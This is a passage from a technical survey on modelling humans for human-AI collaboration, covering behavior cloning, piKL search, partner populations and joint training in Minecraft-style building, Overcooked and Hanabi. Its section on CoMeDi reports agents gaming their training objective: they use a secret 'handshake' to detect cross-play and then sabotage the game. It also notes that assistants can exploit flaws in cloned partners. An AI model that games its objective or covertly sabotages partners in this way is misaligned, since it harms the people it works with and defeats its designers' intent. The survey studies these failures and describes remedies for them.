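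- The person's previous action serves as an extra input. Without it, the score rose to 2.40.

Removing augmentation or dropout also reduced how much of the house the model completed in ten minutes, from 41% to 35% and 30% respectively. Removing the memory or the previous action did not, with the model completing 43% and 44%. The memory and the previous action apparently made the model more like a person but did not help it build faster.

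The human model's memory departs from the formal definition of the game, in which the human policy depends only on the state and the goal. But each person behaves consistently, so the last few minutes of behavior indicate whether the model should imitate a fast builder or a slow one. This lets one network imitate several people. The assistant's problem is still a POMDP, with the human model's memory added to the part of the state that the assistant can't observe.

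BC-combined has the best cross entropy of the eight models, yet after ten minutes it had built only 41% of the house, about half as much as people had. Cross entropy measures the model's predictions only in situations that people got into, but when the model plays by itself, its errors compound. Even if it made a sensible choice 99% of the time, it would have only a 37% chance of making 100 sensible choices in a row.

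*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that in Overcooked, clones trained on limited data can also favor one dominant action and occasionally stall unless something random disturbs them.

An assistant that trains with a clone may learn to exploit such flaws. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and rely on hints. When the assistant tries something new during training, the clone's response has no basis in human data. Hu and colleagues warn that the assistant may build a strategy on these arbitrary responses, and that real people may find the strategy senseless and even quit.

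### How piKL works

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, started from a problem in chess and Go. Networks that imitate strong players are weaker than the players they imitate, while AlphaZero is stronger but often plays in ways that people find hard to understand. Their remedy was to run a search that begins from the imitation. In MBAG it works as follows:

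1. Behavior cloning produces a policy τ, where τ(s, a) is the probability that a person would take action a in state s.
2. Before each move, the model runs Monte Carlo tree search. In every simulated state, the search tries the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{PUCT}}\,\tau(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where Q(s, a) is the average reward found so far after action a, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it.

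3. After each simulation, the search updates Q and N for the actions on its path.
4. After the last simulation, the model chooses its real action, favoring the actions that the search tried most often.

The simulated human knows the blueprint, so this search can calculate the exact reward for every block, which an assistant's search could not do.

The constant c_PUCT sets how much weight the search gives to imitation. Suppose the search has visited a state 16 times. It has tried action A nine times, with an average reward of 0.5, and people choose A half the time. It has tried action B three times, with an average reward of 1, but people choose B only 5% of the time. If c_PUCT is 1, A scores 0.7 and B scores 1.05, so the search tries B next. If c_PUCT is 10, A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, so it tries A.

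Jacob and colleagues explain that the resulting policy π approximately solves

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_a Q(s,a)\,\pi(s,a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi).$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when π equals τ and grows as π departs from it. (The published formula has a plus sign before this term, which would reward play unlike a human's.) Its weight λ rises with c_PUCT. For a fixed number of simulations, a very large c_PUCT makes π reproduce the clone, and one close to zero makes π choose the action with the highest estimated reward.

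In chess and Go, adding a moderate amount of search to a model cloned from human play made it both stronger and better at predicting human moves. A clone of chess players rated about 1900 predicted their moves 53.2% of the time. With 50 simulations per move, accuracy rose to 54.3% at a c_PUCT of 2 but fell to 52.4% at 0.5, which gives reward more weight. In Go, the best setting raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, the model with search predicted human moves better than the clone alone and beat it in more than 90% of games.

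In MBAG, search made the model much faster but slightly less accurate. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values of c_PUCT for piKL-combined:

- At 10, it had built 39% of the house after three minutes, when people had built 25%, and its cross entropy on solo play was 2.28.
- At 30, it built 26% in three minutes and 75% in ten, close to people's 25% and 80%, with a cross entropy of 1.98.
- At 50, the cross entropy fell to 1.91, but the model built only 65% in ten minutes.

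No value matched people on everything, so they chose 30 as a compromise. At 30, the model was slightly ahead of people after five minutes and slightly behind after ten.

The MBAG version also leaves out the network that Jacob and colleagues used to estimate the value of a new state, and it plans as though the other player will do nothing. That assumption may explain why adding search worsened predictions more on assisted play, where cross entropy rose from 1.99 to 2.20, than on solo play, where it rose from 1.89 to 1.98.

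The search never tries most actions, so the method gives them a probability of zero. If a person took even one of these actions, the cross entropy would be infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore approximated the policy that the search would reach after infinitely many simulations, which gives every action some probability.

A designer can also balance reward and similarity to human play during training instead of searching at every move. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate human Hanabi play, then improved them with reinforcement learning, adding a penalty for departing from the original imitation. They used the resulting models as proxy humans for testing other agents.

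### Testing each assistant with every human model

Neither score directly measures whether a human model produces a good assistant. So Laidlaw and colleagues used AssistanceZero to train one assistant with each of the eight human models, then tested each assistant with all the other human models for 100 episodes per pairing. They measured how much of the house the pair completed and how many blocks the human model had to place or break, and compared both with the results of the same human model building alone.

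In most pairings, the assistant reduced the human model's work, and at least as much of the house was finished. The assistants trained with piKL models did best on both measures, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. One reason may be that an assistant has few chances to learn how to help slower people when it trains with a simulated human who finishes a house in five minutes. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the piKL-combined assistant for their later experiments.

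This is a stricter test than checking each assistant with the model it trained with, but the test partners are not independent. Six of the eight models learned from the same 18 episodes, and three of those six are the other three with search added. Doing well with all six shows that an assistant can tolerate different modeling methods, but not that it can work with unfamiliar people.

Hu and colleagues had earlier used the same method in Hanabi. They improved a clone with piKL, trained a best response to it, and tested that agent with real players. The agent scored higher with unfamiliar partners than human experts did. A simpler agent, trained with a clone that piKL had not improved, also outscored the experts, which suggests that search is not always necessary when the clone is good enough.

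### Needing less human data

Boltzmann rationality needs no recordings but treats each mistake as independent of the others. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A four days in a row. Boltzmann rationality still predicts B for the fifth day, because under that model past choices carry no information about future ones once the goal is known.

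Their alternative applies the same formula to whole policies instead of separate actions or paths:

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, J(\pi)\big),$$

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but each simulated person keeps to one policy. Seeing route A on Monday therefore makes the policies that favor A more likely, and with them the prediction of A on Tuesday.

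There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that takes the state and a random vector as input and produces a different policy for each vector. Training favors policies that earn a high return, and a second network helps keep them varied. To predict a person's actions, the method infers which policies fit the actions seen so far. It needs no human data beforehand if the designer knows the reward.

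In recordings of people playing in three Overcooked kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The Boltzmann policy distribution predicted them nearly as well as behavior cloning, and it adapted to each person within an episode of less than three minutes. When paired with a proxy human, assistants trained with the Boltzmann policy distribution also scored higher than those trained with Boltzmann rationality. Surprisingly, giving these assistants a memory to help them adapt to their partner's habits made little difference.

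The cooks in Overcooked share a known goal, but in an assistance game the assistant does not know the person's goal, and an action can reflect either that goal or a habit. For example, a person who keeps placing wood may want a wooden house or may just prefer to do the wooden parts first. The method would have to infer the person's goal and habits together. Laidlaw and colleagues did not include it among their eight MBAG models.

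*Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) keeps behavior cloning but starts from an agent trained by self-play, meaning with copies of itself, across many kitchen layouts. The human model begins with a copy of that agent's weights and is then fine-tuned on human play. A new network acts almost at random, so cloning has to use scarce recordings to teach it basics such as carrying onions to the pot. The self-play agent is a better starting point because people usually act closer to optimally than randomly.

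The experiment replaced real people with a simulated human fitted partly to real data. The simulated human played one game in each of 40 kitchens, and half of these games were used as training data. Ordinary behavior cloning delivered no soup in any of five new kitchens. The version that started from the self-play agent earned much more reward, although the two had almost the same cross entropy.

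The explanation is that the simulated human spent much of its time waiting. The game runs fast, and the simulated human, like real players, did nothing on about 55% of steps. A model that assigned 55% probability to doing nothing and split the rest evenly among the other five actions would have a cross-entropy of 1.41, against 1.79 for guessing evenly among all six. Its predictions would seem informed, but it would never cook anything. In further tests, assistants trained with the improved human models earned the most in almost all of the five kitchens, sometimes by slim margins, while an assistant trained with the ordinary clone did worse than the self-play agent.

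Both piKL and the optimal behavior prior use reward to make the human model competent and recordings of people to give it human habits. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using their improved clone as the starting policy for piKL's search. This would be a natural experiment for MBAG, where the plain clone is slow.

To get more varied behavior from the recordings, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, used a vision-language model to describe what people did in them. They then trained a generator to produce similar descriptions, in encoded form, from recent events. They also trained a policy to act on both the description and the situation. Two simulated people can therefore act differently in the same situation, and a designer can request a style by typing it. In Overcooked, these agents scored higher with proxy humans than agents from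 other cloning methods did.

### What five people's play can stand for

Small samples are normal in this field. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trains its human models on 9 to 14 recorded games per Overcooked kitchen and keeps another three to five for a proxy human. Carroll and colleagues released these recordings with the game. By contrast, Dizdarević and colleagues had 101,096 two-player games of Hanabi. Designers of text-based assistants can use a language model to simulate the user, but MBAG's clones had to learn from the 18 episodes.

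The MBAG clones still seem to have been short of data, since doubling the number of recordings helped more than matching them to the situation. On assisted play, the clone trained on assisted episodes scored 2.06, slightly better than the 2.15 of the clone trained on solo episodes. Training on both kinds lowered the score to 1.99. On solo play, adding the assisted episodes lowered the score from 2.11 to 1.89.

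Five people can probably represent what most builders have in common, such as their speed, their pauses and the way they work along a wall, but probably not rare habits. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) trained a clone on 1,700 human games of Hanabi. To check which unspoken conventions it had learned, they compared how often its plays failed with how often they should fail if hints meant only what they literally say. The clone learned the most common convention well. But experienced players also use hints about one card to signal something about another, and when they do, their plays fail 40 to 49 percentage points less often than the literal hints imply. The clone's plays failed 5.7 points more often than the literal hints imply, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it had lost this convention.

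Search can add some behavior that is missing from the recordings. Breaking a misplaced block earns reward, so a piKL human model will tend to correct a wall that is too high even if none of the five people ever did so. Search will not produce gestures that have meaning only between people, such as placing one block as a hint and waiting for the helper to take over.

Four of the five people had played Minecraft before, and the instructions for the solo episodes were to build quickly and efficiently. A beginner who struggles with the controls, or someone who enjoys building and would rather not have help, may behave quite differently. The helper in the recordings was also a competent person, but during training the simulated human spends much of its time next to a half-trained assistant that may fill in a doorway or dig up a finished floor. The recordings contain little evidence of how people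 react to such mistakes.

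## Training with populations of simulated partners

A human model fitted to five people can produce only a limited range of behavior. A designer can train the assistant with many different simulated partners instead of refining one model, hoping that any real person will resemble some of them. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from Overcooked-AI, where both cooks know the goal. This evidence concerns zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner that the assistant did not train with.

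### Why self-play suits chess better than cooking

Self-play, in which an agent trains only with copies of itself, has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. Carroll and colleagues use a small payoff tree to explain why it is riskier in cooperation. An AI player and then a human player each choose left or right. In the competitive version, the human tries to keep the AI's payoff low. The AI goes right, expecting the human to go left and limit it to 3 points. If the human goes right by mistake, the AI gets 7. In the cooperative version, both players want a high payoff. The AI goes left, because a perfect partner would then choose the move that gives both players 8. If the human chooses the other move, both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

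An opponent's mistake can only help a player who has prepared for perfect play, but a partner's mistake can ruin a plan that relied on them. Copies of one agent can also develop private codes. In Hanabi, for example, agents that trained together learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would guess.

### Self-play against a human model

To measure the problem, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked-AI and kept 12 to 17 games for each of the five kitchens. They divided each kitchen's games at random into two groups and used behavior cloning to train a human model on each group. One clone was available for training, and they used the other, the proxy human, only for testing. The clones sometimes got stuck, so a fixed rule made them act at random after three steps in one place. In three kitchens, most of the clones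 scored about as well as an average person, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

The experiment compared three ways of training a partner for people:

- PPO in self-play.
- Population-based training, in which pairs of agents from a population play together, and altered copies of the best agents regularly replace the worst.
- PPO with the training clone as partner, after a start in self-play.

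The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but with the proxy human they struggled to match even a clone that imitated people. The agent trained with the clone did much better, and came closer to the performance of an agent trained with the proxy human.

The failures came from rigid behavior. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for the person to serve soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, self-play and population agents usually acted as if everyone would move in the same direction around the ring, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

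Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each paired with one type of agent. The pattern was the same but weaker. The agent trained with the clone scored highest in three kitchens and about level with the better of its rivals in the other two. Its lead across all five kitchens was statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap narrowed because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving area even when a person was in the way, and people learned to keep clear of it, which the proxy human could not learn to do.

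These results don't show why the clone helped. The agent may have learned from it how people behave, or the clone may just have behaved more erratically than a self-play partner, so that the agent practiced in more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, but acknowledged that training in a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance without human data.

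### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested that possibility. Their method, fictitious co-play, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents in self-play, each from different random starting weights. Since they never meet, they can settle on different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks come face to face.
2. Save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. This gives 96 partners, from beginners to experts, at no extra training cost.
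3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the pool. Its recurrent network lets it adapt to each partner during a game.

The new agent is a best response to the pool as a whole. It can't rely on one convention, because the next partner may not follow it, and it can't rely on the partner to learn.

Including earlier, less skilled versions of the partners in the training pool mattered most. Teams with a proxy human delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game when the pool included these versions and 4.7 when it held only finished agents. With partners that acted at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Varying the design of the partners' networks helped only when the pool lacked earlier versions.

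In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a behavior-cloned human model, and participants preferred it. It used the two pots slightly more evenly than people did, whereas the other agents strongly favored one.

This is good evidence that human data isn't needed in these kitchens, but the cloned model was a weak baseline. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half the data for the training clone, which is less than half of what Carroll and colleagues had.

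*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with more recordings and a harder kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter. The cooks can make onion or tomato soup, and one wrong ingredient can spoil a pot. In that kitchen, the agent trained with a cloned human model scored higher with real people than agents trained with any of three simulated populations. Simulated variety seems to be enough when a kitchen allows few strategies, but with more strategies, a simulated population is more likely to miss the ones people use.

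### Partners with private preferences

One reason a pool of simulated partners can miss some human behaviors is that all its members pursue the same reward. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* with a kitchen called Distant Tomato. Onion and tomato soup both earn points, but the tomatoes are farther away, so every partner in a fictitious co-play pool learned to cook only onions. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent trained with that pool spoiled it by adding onions.

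Their method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), gives each simulated partner a private reward:

$$R_w(s, a^H, a^R) = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \cdots + w_m\phi_m.$$

Each φ counts a game event, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weights w set how much each event adds to or subtracts from the partner's private reward. Yu and colleagues draw many sets of weights at random. For each set, they train a partner to maximize its private reward alongside an agent that maximizes the game's score. They then keep the partners whose event counts differ most. The final pool has 36 partners, half with private rewards and half trained on the score. The assistant trains with this pool to maximize the score, without access to the weights.

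Yu and colleagues prove that for any human policy that depends only on the state, some private reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. This guarantee is weak, because a reward of zero everywhere satisfies it by making every policy equally good. The method's practical value depends on choosing events that people care about, which takes knowledge of the game.

With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the HSP agent averaged 277.9 points in Distant Tomato. Three agents whose training partners all pursued the score got between 15.6 and 23.3. With cloned human models in the ordinary onion kitchens, HSP had little or no advantage, probably because those kitchens give partners fewer choices to have preferences about.

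Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, first played freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, clearly preferring HSP. The volunteers then tried to score as high as possible. In Distant Tomato, the HSP agent correctly added an average of 1.41 tomatoes per game to pots that already held some, while the other three agents never did. When people cooked onions instead, the HSP agent scored 340.3, close to the 343.7 scored by the best of the other agents. In a kitchen with three pots, HSP teams averaged 382.5 points and the others at most 323.5, largely because the other agents tended to ignore the middle pot.

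### Conventions that clash

Partners can also differ in ways that don't matter to a teammate. Two cooks who walk to the same pot by different routes take different actions, but either could replace the other without disrupting a teammate's work. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) therefore measures difference by pairing agents that trained separately, which is called cross-play. A new convention adds little if it scores well when paired with one already in the pool.

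Their algorithm, CoMeDi, builds the pool one convention at a time. Each new convention π_n maximizes

$$J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \alpha\, J(\pi_n, \pi^*) + \beta\, J_{\text{mixed}}(\pi_n, \pi^*),$$

where π* is the existing convention that works best with it, and α and β are weights. The first term rewards playing well with a copy, and the second penalizes playing well with π*. As an invented example, suppose that two candidates each score 200 with a copy, but one scores 180 with π* and the other 40. With α at 1 and β at 0, the candidates are worth 20 and 160, so the algorithm prefers the one that clashes.

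Without the third term, agents can exploit the training objective. An agent might put a plate in an odd place at the start of a game. A copy of the agent will pick the plate up, and the two cook normally. If the partner leaves it there, this reveals that the game is cross-play, where a low score counts in the agent's favor, so the agent sabotages the game. Sarkar and colleagues call this signal a handshake. Their remedy, mixed-play, starts some games with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves, then switches to self-play without notice and rewards a high score, so sabotage after a failed handshake reduces the agent's reward.

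They tested mixed-play in a small game where two players try to land on the same spot of a line and take a large penalty for stepping off it. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off in 16% of cross-play games. With β at 0.5, this never happened, and the new convention earned a perfect score when paired with a copy of itself. With β at 1, the new convention matched the first one in 24% of games, so too much mixed-play reduces the diversity it is meant to protect.

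For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues trained one agent to play well with itself while imitating every convention in a pool of eight. In Coordination Ring, 25 people averaged 3.68 with this agent, 2.48 with a version without mixed-play, 2.08 with a self-play agent, and 3.25 with an expert human partner. Twenty of the 25 mostly followed the convention that ordinary self-play had found first, but none kept to a single convention throughout.

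CoMeDi did badly in Multi-strategy Counter, where no partner in its pool learned to use tomatoes. Liang and colleagues say this is because an onion cook and a tomato cook can together create a situation that no later move will fix, which discourages including both in the pool.

### Generating new partners

Liang and colleagues' method, GAMMA, replaces a fixed list of partners with a model that generates new ones. The model is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on recorded games. The encoder compresses one player's behavior over a whole game into a short list of numbers, z, which might reflect skill or a preferred route. The decoder predicts that player's next action from z and the game so far. Training also keeps the values of z close to a standard bell curve, so that a random draw from the curve usually decodes into a plausible player. In each episode of the assistant's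 training, it plays with a partner whose z is newly drawn and may fall between two recorded styles. The assistant learns with PPO.

The recordings can come from simulated agents, people or both. To favor human styles, Liang and colleagues train the model on simulated games, then fine-tune it on a small number of human games and sample z near its average for those human games.

Eighty people tested the agents in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. Maximum entropy population training (MEP) builds a pool of partners by giving them extra reward for acting differently from the pool's average. In Multi-strategy Counter, an agent trained directly with an MEP pool scored 64, while one trained with partners that GAMMA generated from the same pool scored 88. The version that combined simulated and human data scored highest in both kitchens, 60% and 43% above the best earlier methods.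 When the model was trained only on human games, it improved on ordinary cloning only half the time, presumably because there were too few games. A modest number of human games therefore seems most useful for steering a model that has learned from simulated play.

A generator cannot make up for a useful strategy that no partner in its pool discovered. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) tests agents in a kitchen called Pipeline, where an onion must pass through a longer chain of steps before it reaches a pot, so agents seldom stumble on a reward. The paper's method rewards simulated partners for actions that make a teammate's useful response more likely, then trains the assistant to steer play toward the patterns of the pool's best teams. In Pipeline tests with ten people, it averaged 251.4 points, against 217.0 for MEP and 173.7 for GAMMA. GAMMA scored below MEP, the reverse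 of the earlier result, so a ranking from one kitchen may not hold in another. The new method also led in Forced Coordination tests with ten teams of two people and one agent, scoring 479.1 points against 435.1 for MEP and 423.0 for GAMMA.

### State blocking

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) get variety by making certain situations unpleasant for the partner. They pick one or more states from earlier play and subtract a penalty from the partner's reward that grows as play approaches them:

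$$\tilde{R} = R - \alpha \sum_{\tilde{s}} \frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1} - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon}.$$

Here each s̃ is a blocked state, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A partner that has to avoid a certain corner will find another sensible, though usually slower, way to deliver soup. One network learns to play all these partners, taking the blocked states as an input. The assistant trains half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself. It receives the ordinary reward and is not given the blocked states. Blocking an essential state, such as picking up a plate, would make the partner useless, so the algorithm gradually stops blocking states when doing so greatly reduces the reward.

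The table gives average scores for most of the methods that Kang and colleagues tested. Except in the first row, each agent played with agents from other training runs of the same method.

| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, with its own copy | 158 | 287 | 253 | 200 |
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious co-play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
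| MEP | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| GAMMA | 74 | 142 | 182 | 129 |
| Self-play across kitchens | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

The first two rows show how much self-play depends on private conventions. In Forced Coordination, changing only the partner's random starting weights reduced the score from 200 to 10. In Counter Circuit, the score for state blocking fell to 38 when the assistant trained only with copies of itself and to 69 when it trained only with the blocked partners, so the method needs both kinds of partner.

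Forty people played one-minute games with seven kinds of agent in all five kitchens. State blocking scored highest in every kitchen. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for team coordination. However, Kang and colleagues had trained the method in the same kitchens where people tested it, and had tuned the penalty size and the number of blocked states separately for each one.

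### Changing the kitchen as well as the partner

An assistant working in an unfamiliar home can't have that benefit. Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent on arbitrary layouts, which might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agent trains only in self-play, but in a stream of automatically generated kitchens, so a habit such as always using the top pot is of little use. The agent cooperated with new partners, including people, in kitchens it had never seen, which suggests that self-play fails partly because researchers usually train the agent in a single kitchen.

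Varied rooms do not remove conventions altogether. Zhang, Liang and colleagues, in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, examined agents trained in this way and found that they still disagreed. In Counter Circuit, some agents holding an onion below a pot preferred to walk left, while others preferred to turn and use the pot. Their own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, combines varied rooms with varied partners in two stages:

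1. Several agents train separately in self-play across generated kitchens. Six of them, saved early, midway and late in training, form the partner pool.
2. A new agent trains with these frozen partners, also across generated kitchens, for 3 billion steps.

Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination with standard networks and got poor results. The new method adds a second task. A recurrent network summarizes the history as a list of numbers z_t, from which the agent must predict the next state as well as choose its action. The prediction loss is

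$$L_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t^R)\right],$$

and training maximizes the expected return minus a multiple of this loss. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so z_t has to contain information about the partner. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered scores with unfamiliar agents.

The network learned enough about its partner that a simple classifier could predict from z_t alone whether the partner came from early, middle or late in training, and the classifier became more accurate as the game went on. The agent's behavior also changed with the partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, one pot needs one onion and a nearer pot needs two. The agent tends to use the nearer pot and leave the last onion to a skilled partner, but with a beginner it tends to finish the other pot itself so that at least one soup gets made.

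In tests between AI agents, Cross-Environment Co-Play had the highest average score across the five standard kitchens, even though it had never trained in them and the methods designed for a single kitchen had trained in each one separately. In 100 further generated kitchens, the single-kitchen methods failed, and Cross-Environment Co-Play also beat self-play across kitchens. Its lead over self-play across environments was larger in a simple game where two players must meet at one of two places. When both the places and the partner were new, self-play across environments earned about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play.

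Seventy-three people played Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring for 200 steps with each of six agents: Cross-Environment Co-Play, self-play across kitchens, fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher on average than the others. In the survey, people rated it the most adaptive, least frustrating and least likely to get in their way. Both kitchens were new to this agent. People did not play in the 100 generated kitchens, so the evidence for broader generalization comes from AI partners.

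### When the goal is hidden

For each MBAG episode, a designer could draw a partner from a pool in addition to drawing a house. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test this, since they trained each assistant with a single human model. Agents trained on reward alone were the worst human models in their comparison, but a varied pool that included beginners might do better.

Variety would have a cost that Overcooked does not show. When the goal is hidden, the assistant needs a joint belief about the goal θ and the partner's style z:

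$$b_t(\theta, z) \propto b_{t-1}(\theta, z)\, \pi_H(a_t^H \mid s_t, \theta, z).$$

In the earlier example of the stone and wooden houses, one stone block raised the assistant's belief in stone from 50% to 80%. If half the partners in the pool are beginners who choose at random between the two materials, the same block raises the belief to only 65%, because the probability of a stone block falls from 0.8 to 0.65 when the goal is stone and rises from 0.2 to 0.35 when it is wood. Beginners in the pool teach an Overcooked agent to cope with clumsy partners, but in hidden-goal assistance, too many of them would also teach the agent to give less weight to what people do, so it would wait longer before helping.

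The success of agents trained without human data is also weaker evidence for MBAG. Strouse and colleagues note that their method requires a known, fixed reward and that their agents cannot infer human preferences in general. An MBAG assistant has to infer the goal from people's actions, so it matters more whether its simulated partners reveal their goals as people do.

HSP comes closest to hidden-goal assistance, because each partner pursues a reward that the assistant can't see. The difference is in what the assistant maximizes. Write J(π_w, π_R; R) for the expected return under reward R when the assistant plays with the partner whose private weights are w. The two objectives are then

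$$\text{HSP: } \max_{\pi_R} \mathbb{E}_w\left[J(\pi_w, \pi_R; R_{\text{score}})\right] \qquad \text{assistance: } \max_{\pi_R} \mathbb{E}_w\left[J(\pi_w, \pi_R; R_w)\right].$$

In Distant Tomato, the goals of helping the partner get what it wants and scoring points mostly agree, since tomato soup also earns points. The two goals differ with another scripted partner that Yu and colleagues used, which keeps putting dishes on the counters. In Counter Circuit, the HSP agent scored 78.5 with this partner and the others scored at most 57.2, because the HSP agent was better at making soup despite the dishes. If the partner really wanted dishes on the counters, an assistant in an assistance game would help put them there.

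## Training the simulated human and the assistant together

A designer who has no recordings of people can let the human's side of the game learn as well. Two untrained agents play the assistance game, only one of them sees the goal, and both receive the reward. Joint training searches over both policies:

$$\max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_R} J(\pi_H, \pi_R).$$

With a fixed human model, training can change only the assistant's policy, π_R. Joint training can change both policies, so the best joint pair scores at least as well as any fixed human model paired with its best response. Self-play in Overcooked also trains both cooks, but both know the recipe. In an assistance game, the simulated human has to learn to reveal the goal while the assistant learns to recognize it.

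The designer can deploy only π_R. A person replaces π_H, so a high joint score for π_H and π_R does not guarantee that the person and π_R will do well together.

### Learning which fruit to collect

Woodward and colleagues trained both the simulated human and the assistant in their small grid game. The grid holds ten objects of two kinds, and an episode lasts ten steps. When either player collects an object, both gain a point if it is the right kind and lose a point if it is the wrong kind. The simulated human sees which kind is right. The assistant sees neither the goal nor the rewards during the episode, so it can't work out the right kind by collecting an object and checking the score. The players can't exchange messages, so the assistant's only evidence of the goal is how the simulated human moves.

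Each player has a recurrent network that estimates Q, the total future reward to expect after each action. Q-learning repeatedly moves the estimate for the chosen action toward

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h_{t+1}, a'),$$

where h is what the player has observed so far. Both networks learn at once, so each player's environment keeps changing as its partner changes. This makes training unstable. For a version of the game with images as input, Woodward and colleagues split the joint estimate into three parts:

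$$Q \approx V(h^H, h^R) + A^H(h^H, a^H) + A^R(h^R, a^R).$$

V estimates how well the team is doing, and each A estimates how good one player's action is compared with the alternatives. The assistant needs only A^R to act, so it can later play without the simulated human's network. Even with this change, 64% of training runs became unstable, compared with 75% for two separate networks.

Different rules led the pairs to different ways of sharing the goal:

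- When each move cost the simulated human 0.4 points, the assistant did most of the collecting and earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points. In one episode, it inferred the goal from the fact that its partner stayed still.
- When the players could see only neighboring cells, the assistant followed the simulated human until a move gave the goal away, then went off to collect objects alone.
- In an L-shaped corridor with one object, the assistant knew the goal in half the episodes. When it didn't, it stepped into the simulated human's view. The simulated human went to look at the object, then moved one step closer if the assistant should collect it and stayed put if not.

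In the corridor, the simulated human and the assistant in effect exchanged a question and an answer, which nobody had programmed them to do. The example is modest because there were only eight possible tasks and the pair had trained on all of them.

Ten people then took the simulated human's place in the image version, where the goal was lemons or plums. After ten practice games alone and ten with an assistant, each person played 20 games of each kind. They averaged 3.8 points alone and 4.2 with the assistant, a statistically significant gain. The pairs of simulated human and assistant that had trained together averaged 4.6.

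In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. Without those games, the average was 4.7, about the same as for the trained pairs. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the assistants coordinated as well with people as with their training partners but sometimes misread what people wanted. The comparison slightly favors the games with people, since it removes failures only from that group. The study also had no assistant trained with a fixed human model, so it shows that joint training can help people but not that it helps more than the alternatives.

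### Private codes

Joint training can produce private codes, like the color hints in Hanabi. Suppose there are ten goals and ten signals, and the signals have no other effect. Any one-to-one matching of goals to signals works perfectly, and there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, such codes. Two pairs that each choose a code at random will agree on an average of one signal in ten.

Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, observed this in agents with simulated bodies. One agent moved its joints to convey one of ten meanings, and the other had to guess the meaning. Pairs that had trained together were almost always right, but the same agents did poorly with partners from other pairs.

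Bullard and colleagues tried to make one code more natural than the rest by penalizing the energy used in movement and making some meanings more common than others. The best code then uses the gestures that take the least energy for the most common meanings. Strangers could in principle work this out independently, but the agents rarely found that code. After learning from some of the trained agents, a new observer that saw only the energy of each gesture understood other agents about 34% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common meaning. Training the gesturing agents first to save energy, then letting their partners see the whole movement, raised this to about 61%.

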